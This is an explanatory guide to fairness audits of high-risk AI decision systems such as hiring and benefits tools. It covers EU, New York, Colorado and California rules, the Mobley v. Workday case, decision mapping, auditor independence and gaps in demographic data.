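# Fairness audits of high-risk AI systems: what each part should show

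## What a fairness audit is and which laws ask for one

A fairness audit checks an AI system and the process around it against stated criteria, and documents whether they disadvantage groups of people without justification. Most audits cover systems that help organisations make decisions about individuals, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or selects benefit claims for investigation. EU law classes many of these systems as high-risk because an error can deprive a person of a job or an income. New York City explicitly requires such an audit. Most other laws either require some of the documents an audit would examine or leave the employer or bank to defend its results in court.

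The process around the system belongs in the definition because a model can rank men and women evenly in a test and still lead to unequal hiring, for instance if recruiters add their own filter afterwards. *Checklist for AI Auditing*, a method Galdon Clavell wrote for the European Data Protection Board in 2023, therefore separates the model (the trained algorithm), the system (the whole product, with its data feeds and screens) and the process (the path of a case from arrival to decision). The checklist carries the author's views, not the board's. The auditor begins with a model card, a short standard document on what the model is for and how its makers trained and tested it. Next comes a map of the system, which the developers correct and complete. The auditor then looks for points where bias can enter, tests for it and writes the report.

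Most of that effort goes into what happens before and after the model's calculation, because a very accurate model can still do harm where it is used. Galdon Clavell also concedes that any audit is limited because it starts from an existing system, so the method includes no step for considering whether the organisation should have one.

### Providers, deployers and auditors

The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the Act's current wording. A provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software company that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and a retailer that screens applicants with the tool is a deployer. A bank that builds and runs its own credit model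 is both.

The Act does not define "auditor". The word ordinarily means whoever carries out the examination, who may be staff of the provider or deployer, a firm that one of them pays, or outside researchers who can see only what the public can. Insiders can see more of the system than outside researchers, but they also have more reason to be lenient.

### How an audit differs from neighbouring procedures

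An impact assessment is a forecast that an organisation's staff write before the organisation starts to use a system. It describes whom the system could harm and what the staff would do about it. An audit needs evidence of what the system has done, in tests or in use, and the impact assessment is one of the documents an auditor checks.

A conformity assessment under the AI Act is a product check that demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The provider is responsible for the assessment, and for hiring, credit and benefits systems it carries out the assessment without an outside body. The requirements include a search for bias in the data. But the assessment covers the product as the provider ships it, and an employer may still use that product badly.

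A regulator's inspection has a different purpose from an audit. As Galdon Clavell notes, a data protection authority may be looking for evidence of an infringement, and its remit is the processing of personal data, not technology as such. Inspectors also have legal powers that a hired auditor lacks. Article 77 of the amended AI Act gives national bodies that enforce equality law a right to documents that providers and deployers keep under the Act. These bodies request the documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products.

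### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law recognises two broad ways to discriminate, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. It doesn't require intent, unlike disparate treatment, the nearest US concept. A hiring model that subtracts points for being female would be a clear example. An auditor can check the model's inputs or compare its outputs for two applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's sex.

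Indirect discrimination arises from a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can defend the rule by showing a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary to reach it. The US counterpart is disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. A claim goes through up to three steps:

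- the claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups;
- the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity;
- the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

Indirect discrimination is the harder problem for AI systems. A model that never receives an applicant's sex can still mark applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women. The auditor has to compare results by group to find out whether this happens, because the list of inputs won't show it. The auditor then has to ask whether there is a good enough reason for the practice behind any difference.

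### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The simplest fairness calculation uses selection rates and impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable result. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

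Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not it is intended. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it. Federal agencies set out the rule in their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to help choose which cases deserved attention. Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 does not determine whether a practice is lawful, and the cut-off does not account for the number of people used to calculate the percentages.

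### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's audit law, Local Law 144 of 2021, is based on this calculation. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. It covers software that employers and employment agencies use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year. The auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

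The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so that Hispanic women, for example, have a separate figure. If the tool scores candidates rather than selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample and compares those shares. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

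New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies once it posts the figure, though that figure may supply the first step of a disparate-impact case against it. The audit does not cover age or disability. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that regards its tool as one input among several can decide that the law does not apply, and few of the employers that researchers checked had posted an audit.

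### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, the legal theory that gives impact ratios their legal weight. On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that rest on it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

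An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the 1991 provisions on employment remain in force. Workers and applicants can still sue under them and under state laws. Requests for the numbers are now likely to come from private claimants or state agencies, and only rarely from federal investigators.

### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have given deployers a general duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination and required them to carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the act took effect. The new act drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

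The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) leaves mainly a set of rights for individuals. It covers technology that materially influences decisions on education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Deployers must give notice that they use such technology. After an adverse outcome, they have thirty days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it in plain language. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Deployers and developers (the act's word for providers) must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. These requirements do not show whether one group fares worse than another, although an auditor could start from version histories and notices of adverse outcomes.

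The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The attorney general must adopt detailed rules before that date. The office filed a first proposal, still an interim draft, on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Crenshaw asked for twelve more months on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

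One of California's two sets of rules comes from the state's Civil Rights Council, whose regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply existing employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. They do not require an audit, but they give employers a reason to commission one. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. They also remain liable when software made or heavily influenced the decision, which PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) presents as central to the state's approach.

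The second set, under California's privacy law, starts to apply to automated decisions on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. It gives people notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that many systems will fall outside it because it binds only businesses the privacy law covers. It also applies only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a higher threshold than Colorado's.

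### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act goes further than any of these laws, but its main duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and the EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament and Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, as Fazlioglu recounts in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

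- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, among them hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices;
- 2 August 2030 as the final date for systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the duties began.

Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt. An auditor will need to find out when the first copy went on sale and what the vendor has changed since.

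A provider is also exempt from most of the duties if it concludes that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk of harm. It must document its reasoning, which authorities can request. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants regulators to interpret this exception narrowly and monitor how providers use it.

For systems that stay in the high-risk class, providers must look for biases in their data and correct them. The amended Act lets providers and deployers process sensitive data for that purpose under strict conditions. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell people that the system plays a part in decisions about them. European discrimination law already applies to all these decisions, whatever the AI Act's timetable.

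### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act does not require a fairness audit by that name. The closest thing to one is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which some deployers must complete before they first use an Annex III system. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do one for every Annex III area except critical infrastructure. Any deployer must do one if it uses AI to assess the creditworthiness of individuals or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do one, even though hiring is a high-risk use.

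The assessment has six parts:

- the deployer's process in which the system will work;
- how long and how often the deployer intends to use it;
- the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

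An auditor would want all six parts of the Article 27 assessment, but would also want proof. Article 27 requires descriptions, so a deployer could complete every part without calculating a single selection rate. It could describe its human oversight in full without checking whether reviewers ever overrule the system. The deployer must update the assessment when its contents go out of date and send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template, which the Commission's AI Office must write. FRA has called for clear guidance on how to do these assessments.

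The 2026 amendments left Article 27 largely unchanged. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a commentary by a European civil-society group, some in industry had proposed removing it, and negotiators could in effect have replaced it with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires. ECNL objects to this substitute because organisations do not publish those assessments and rarely cover the full range of rights in them. The final text lets a deployer reuse or cross-refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment but still requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

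### What an audit covers

A fairness audit covers the subjects of Article 27 and also includes measurement, a review of the data and a judgement on the remaining risk.

| Audit area | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, roles and scope | What decision does the system inform, and who is responsible for each part of it? | Records: technical documentation, instructions for use, contracts, version histories |
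| People affected | Which groups does the system reach, and who is missing from the data? | Population data: applicant or claimant figures set against the wider population |
| Data, labels and proxies | Does the system learn from past unfairness, or from stand-ins for protected characteristics? | Data review: sources, definitions of the predicted outcome, links between inputs and group membership |
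| Choice of fairness measure | What would count as equal treatment here, and what does that measure leave out? | Statistical theory, with written reasons for the choice |
| Behaviour before use | Does the result change when only a sign of group membership changes? | Controlled tests, including paired tests |
| Results in use | Do groups receive different results, or suffer different rates of error? | Outcome records: selection rates, impact ratios, later checks on whether decisions were right |
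| Human oversight | Do reviewers catch the system's mistakes, or accept them? | Experiments with reviewers, supported by logs of overruled outputs |
| Explanations and appeals | Can a person find out why they lost, and get a wrong decision changed? | Case files: notices, complaints, appeals and their results |
| Residual risk | What unfairness could remain, and who has accepted it? | The audit report, with a named person's decision to use, change or stop the system |

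## Records of purpose, roles and scope

An audit starts with documents because the auditor needs to know which version of the tool produced the results, who chose its settings and what counts as selection. Someone has to define selection before the auditor can calculate a selection rate. For a hiring tool, it could mean a score above 60, an interview or a job offer, and women may do as well as men on one of these measures and much worse on another.

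### What the documents must establish

The documents should name a particular decision, such as whom to interview for shop-floor jobs. "Recruitment" is too broad, because one tool can affect several decisions in a hiring round.

The records should also state the system's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, this is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so an auditor reads all of these. A provider's descriptions can differ from one another. The US company Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Its website offered to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward in the recruiting process", according to a complaint summarised in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). ("Dispositioning"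 means giving a candidate a final status, often a rejection.) Two years later, the company stated that its AI recruiting tools make no hiring decisions anywhere, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). An auditor who saw both statements would have to find out what the software does at the employer in question.

The records should identify the model version, because a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. They should also give the threshold, which is the score at which a person's treatment changes. A vendor may supply a default threshold that the employer can change, and the records should show who changed it, when and why. They should also show what happens to a person after each possible output, since a score of 58 might lead to automatic rejection at one employer and only a lower place on a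 list at another.

Finally, the documents should list the uses that the provider or deployer has excluded. Testing a tool on applicants for call-centre jobs, for example, does not support using it to choose managers for promotion. If the documents omit any of this information, the auditor should report the gap as a finding.

### Drawing the decision map

A decision map traces one kind of case from first contact to final outcome. At each step, the auditor writes down who acts, what can happen to the person next and what record the step leaves. The map starts before the software is used. In hiring, for example, it includes how vacancies are advertised, because people who never see a vacancy can't apply for it.

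Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, has described the part of the hiring process that an applicant can see. He found jobs advertised on sites such as LinkedIn, followed the links to Workday pages on the employers' websites, created accounts and uploaded his CV. For many of the jobs he also took an assessment or personality test. He was then rejected. The auditor has to map what happened between the upload and the rejection, using contracts, settings, logs and interviews with the staff who handle the applications.

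The table shows a finished map for an invented retailer that receives 1,000 applications for five jobs.

| Step | Who acts | What happens to people | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Retailer and job site | Some people see the vacancy and others do not | Where and when it ran, and any targeting by age or place |
| Application | Applicant, on the vendor's page | 1,000 start and 60 give up | Time stamps, unfinished forms, requests for adjustments |
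| Fixed questions | Retailer writes them, software applies them | 40 fail, for example for lack of a licence | The question, the answer and the automatic result |
| Score | Vendor's model | 900 receive a score | Score, model version, settings in force |
| Threshold | Head of recruitment sets it, software applies it | 500 receive a rejection and 400 go onto a list | The cut-off, its author, its date and the reason for it |
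| Review | Recruiter | The recruiter opens 150 applications and invites 40 people | Which files the recruiter opened, and reasons for rejections |
| Interview and offer | Store manager | Five receive an offer | Interview notes and offers |
| Notice and challenge | Retailer | The others learn the result and may question it | Messages sent, complaints and any changed decisions |

The applicant counts have to add up, and checking them can reveal outcomes that nobody decided. Here the recruiter never opened 250 of the 400 applications on the list. Those 250 applicants missed out on the job just as the 500 below the threshold did, but no one rejected them, and the log may show them as still under consideration.

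The auditor also uses the map to decide where to measure. Suppose that the 900 scored applicants are half men and half women, and that 200 of each pass the threshold. The impact ratio at that step is 1. But the recruiter works down the list from the top and opens 150 applications, 100 from men and 50 from women. Measured by applications opened, the selection rate is 11% for women (50 ÷ 450) and 22% for men (100 ÷ 450), so the impact ratio is 0.5. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which candidates on the first page of results are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. New York's rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out.

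A map drawn from interviews shows how staff believe the process works. To check it, the auditor randomly selects real cases from every point where cases leave the process, including abandoned forms, and traces each through the logs. Mobley says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. That timing would be hard to reconcile with a map in which a recruiter reads every application. The rejection could have come from the vendor's model or from a fixed question the employer wrote, and an auditor would need the log to tell which.

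### When a deployer becomes a provider

The names on the map do not settle who carries which legal duties, because roles under the AI Act depend on what an organisation does with a system. Article 25 turns a deployer, or anyone else in the supply chain, into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
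- it substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. If the retailer began choosing staff for dismissal with a tool that its maker had assessed only for ranking applicants, that change would probably meet this definition. The change of purpose is likely to surprise more organisations. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs has given it a high-risk use that its developer may never have intended.

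The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system. The original provider must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer with the chatbot would have to produce technical documentation for a model whose training data it has never seen. These duties do not apply yet, but an auditor can already compare the deployer's actual use and modifications with the provider's instructions and note where the role may have shifted.

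### Vendor liability in *Mobley v. Workday*

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* could shift responsibility from the employer towards the vendor. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers he had applied to. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday pages and been turned down for all of them, including one that matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

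Workday replied that a software vendor is not an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of the case to continue. Federal employment law defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she reasoned that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it the work of rejecting or advancing candidates. A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over forty, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without its customers' knowledge. She wrote that, without liability for agents, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

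The judge dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency because the complaint did not allege that it found candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it. At that stage a judge must take the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the ruling contains no finding that the software is biased.

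In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants nationwide. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that she considered the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" a unified policy. Workday had objected that the effects could vary between employers, partly because one tool may train itself on each employer's own staff. Lin rejected that as a reason to keep the claims separate, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday said in its filings that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software.

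In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed, including those of people outside the state, along with a claim that Workday's hiring software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that by September the plaintiffs were seeking a wider class action.

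Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Much of the dispute is about facts that a decision map would contain. Workday says that two companies built the three features at issue, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. Applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

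These are Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. An employer that had logged which features were active on which dates, and which applications passed through them, could show which of its own applicants were scored, but many employers may not have kept such logs.

### Criteria fixed in advance

The auditor should choose the criteria before seeing results. Anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the step, threshold or time period that gives the most favourable result, such as the retailer's impact ratio of 1 rather than 0.5.

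Lam and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor uses a public list of conditions that must all hold, each specific enough to allow a clear opinion from the available evidence. The auditor first learns how the system works and what the law requires of it. The company then submits documents for each condition, and the auditor forms a first view. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report gives the result for each condition and an overall opinion, and the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed.

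Their list for New York's Local Law 144 covers much that an impact ratio leaves out, although the law itself requires only the statistical part. Under the list, the company must justify its choice of favourable outcome, such as interviews rather than hires, and the level of any threshold. It must list every setting a user can change, state which ones affect outcomes, give the defaults and disclose the settings used in the analysis. If a ratio falls below 0.8, it must explain why. It must also have completed a risk assessment and made a person or committee accountable for bias, with real influence over changes to the product.

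A pass under these criteria would not prove that a tool is fair. A company could report a ratio of 0.5 and still pass if the auditor accepted its explanation. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the law behind it, and disclose that they all work for a company that has sold such audits since 2022. The list is still useful to an auditor unconnected with that company, because most items require a document or calculation, and the auditor can check whether it exists.

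### What each kind of access can show

An auditor may see only a system's outputs, or the model and how its developers made it, or the organisation's own records, and can answer different questions with each.

Past outputs show how real people fared. With black-box access, the auditor can also submit invented cases and observe the results without seeing inside the system. Cen and Alur regard this access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Models with the same training data or training method can behave quite differently, so knowing the data and the method isn't enough to establish how the model in use behaves. Black-box tests can take place before launch, don't expose trade secrets and still work after the developer changes the model's design. They are also easier to run on software than on recruiters, who may behave better when they know they are being tested.

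Cen and Alur go further and say the results of such tests are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the auditor tests the version and settings that the deployer uses. If each customer configures the tool, or the tool learns from each customer's staff, a test of the vendor's demonstration copy may reveal little about how the tool behaves for any one employer.

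Access to the model itself helps explain a result. The model's structure shows the order of operations, for example that software sorts applicants by type of job, then scores them, then applies a cut-off. This order belongs on the decision map. The training method shows what the developers trained the model to optimize. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. An outside reviewer who had seen the weighting could have asked the company to justify it.

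An auditor needs contracts, minutes, change logs and case files to establish why the organisation chose its threshold, whether anyone warned against it and which applicants went through the system. Neither the model nor its outputs can show this. For example, black-box tests could show whether Workday's features give lower scores to CVs with early graduation dates, but not whether those features ever scored Mobley. Because the organisation under audit wrote its own records, the auditor should test a sample against system logs, which are harder to alter afterwards.

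### What independence requires

Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the organisation under audit, or if the organisation pays for the audit but strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. Journalists and regulators usually fit the first description and commercial auditors the second. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor.

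Without records of an audit's purpose, roles and scope, a company can look for an auditor who is likely to approve its system, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues report that little prevents this in AI auditing, and that an auditor who adopts stricter rules than New York requires takes a business risk.

Lam and colleagues also argue that auditors are more impartial when they check a company's tests than when they run their own, because nobody is detached enough from their own work to judge it. This is reasonable, but they offer no data for it, and they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. A company that runs the tests can also choose which ones to submit. The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing the sample of cases and repeating some of the calculations. The report should disclose who paid for the audit, what else the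 auditor sells to the client, who chose the criteria and whether the client could change the text. Lam and colleagues would let the client correct only factual errors and significant omissions.

### Whether to audit the purpose itself

An independent auditor with full access could still approve a system that should not exist. Galdon Clavell's method has no step for asking whether a system should exist. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) proposes adding one. Auditors would establish who set the objective, what alternatives that person considered and what would happen without AI. They would also ask who controls the system, who gains from it, who bears its errors and whether the people affected can contest it. The paper's main example is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs when the aim was to find those who needed care. Ragnedda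 and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which a contestable choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and then reaches the public with an audit's approval.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that choosing a system's objective is already a policy decision, and that treating it as a fixed specification only protects it from scrutiny. Critics object that auditors who question the objective are entering politics. In their view, elected representatives and courts should decide whether a city scores benefit claimants for fraud, and knowing how to calculate an impact ratio gives nobody special authority over that question. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not make the decision.

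Much of the disagreement goes away if the auditor reports facts about the purpose and leaves others to judge it. Records can show who approved the objective, when, and which alternatives they considered. But two competent auditors could read the same file and disagree about whether the objective is just. Some of these facts already matter in court, because claims of indirect discrimination and disparate impact can depend on the aim of a practice and the alternatives to it. Legislators have also ruled out a few purposes themselves. The AI Act, for example, bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, and an auditor can report a breach of that ban without making a political judgement.

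To check whether the organisation can stop the system in practice, the auditor can also ask who has the authority to switch it off, whether that person has ever done so and how staff would handle cases in progress. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also check whether the contract lets the organisation leave the vendor without losing essential data or services. A public agency whose only copy of its case files is on the vendor's servers may have the right to stop the system but no practical way to do it.

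## Evidence on who is affected and who is missing from the data

A decision map shows what happens to people once they reach the system. To find out whether some groups fare worse, the auditor also needs to know which groups those people belong to and who never reached the system. Many organisations have never recorded the ethnic origin of the people they turn down, and none has records of people who did not apply.

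### Drawing up the list of groups

The auditor's list of characteristics starts with those that discrimination law protects where the system operates. In the EU, these include sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The list should include characteristics for which the organisation has no data, so that the auditor can report the gap.

The audit should also compare combinations of characteristics, because comparing one characteristic at a time can hide a difference. Suppose a tool advances 30 of 50 younger women, 20 of 50 older women, 20 of 50 younger men and 30 of 50 older men. Women, men, younger people and older people each advance at a rate of 50%. But older women and younger men advance at only two-thirds the rate of younger women and older men.

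A repair that narrows the gap for one characteristic, such as race, can worsen results for combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested several repair methods on four prediction tasks that use US census survey data. When a method narrowed the gap by race or by sex, results for combinations of the two got worse in 69.9% of cases. As a baseline, two runs of the unrepaired model that differed only in their random starting point showed the same pattern in 55.0% of cases. Almost all of the difference between 69.9% and 55.0% came from one method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group. An auditor who finds harm to a combined group should therefore repeat the analysis to check whether the harm persists.

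Discrimination law does not list some disadvantaged groups. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, scored students on the risk that they were wrongly claiming a grant for living away from their parents. The rule used type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Amnesty International concluded in its briefing on the system, *Netherlands*, that it discriminated by socio-economic status as well as race. The EU's equality directives do not cover socio-economic status, so an audit limited to the characteristics they list would not have checked for this.

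Software can help find groups that nobody listed in advance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applied a clustering method to data on 214,599 students from 2014. The method starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which risk classifications vary most. The researchers kept back a fifth of the data to test whether the differences were real. In the worst-affected of the three final clusters, DUO's rule had classed 50% of students as high risk, compared with 3% in the least affected. Students in the worst-affected cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. Since the clustering used the same three characteristics as the rule, it was bound to recover much of the rule's logic. The clustering gave the auditors a group to investigate, but they still had to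 judge whether the treatment was discriminatory.

The list should also include people whom the system affects without scoring them, such as the children of a claimant who loses a benefit. These people rarely appear in the system's data, so the auditor has to go through each outcome on the decision map and ask who else it affects. Some systems also have two groups of users. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at LinkedIn that cover both the candidates in a ranking and the people who view it.

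### Comparing the people in the system with an outside population

Selection rates leave out anyone who never applied, so a tool can have equal rates for every group while reaching almost nobody from one of them. To detect this, the auditor compares each group's share of the people in the system with its share of the population the system is meant to serve.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) makes this comparison for Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search a commercial database for candidates and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022 and used the official labour force survey for 2019 to 2021 as its benchmark. Women's share of registered candidates (51.5%) was fairly close to their share of the labour force (47.6%). People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force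 but were absent from the data. Comparing the data with a benchmark cannot explain why a group is missing.

Candidates who registered with the agency could still be missing from its search results. The database returns only the profiles that match a search, and the agency has no record of the others. Staff can filter by sex and age, but nobody records when they do. An auditor would need the search logs to find out whether older candidates registered and then never appeared in the results.

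The choice of benchmark affects the size of the gap. A labour force survey includes people who are content in their jobs, so a count of jobseekers might be a better comparison for the employment agency Barcelona Activa. For a benefits system, the right population is everyone entitled to the benefit, including those who don't claim it. A narrower benchmark can also hide earlier exclusion. If few women could get the training for a trade, comparing their share of applicants with their share of qualified workers will make their low numbers look normal. The auditor should fix the benchmark in advance, like the other criteria, and show a second one where the choice is debatable.

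The comparison should also use the same unit on both sides. Surveys estimate numbers of people, but a file of pairings like Barcelona's lists a candidate ten times if staff match them with ten vacancies.

### Self-reports and official records

The most direct way to find out someone's demographic group is to ask, but many people don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct statistically for who chose to answer. Their corrected figures had the direction of the bias right but not its size.

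The form can also affect the answers. Only 285 of the Barcelona records were for candidates who gave their gender as non-binary or other. Galdón-Clavell suggests the low number could reflect a small population, the design of the registration form or fear of discrimination. The auditor should therefore read the form and find out when people see it, since applicants may be reluctant to disclose a disability on the same page as their qualifications.

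Official statistics can fill gaps in the data without anyone having to ask the people concerned for it. Early estimates of bias at DUO relied on surnames. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied figures on students' countries of birth and origin. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the education minister told parliament that the new figures suggested the bias was "even more pronounced" than previously thought.

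The statistics office supplied group totals without revealing any individual student's origin. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. From these totals, Holstege and colleagues estimated that 41% of students in the worst-affected cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% in the least affected.

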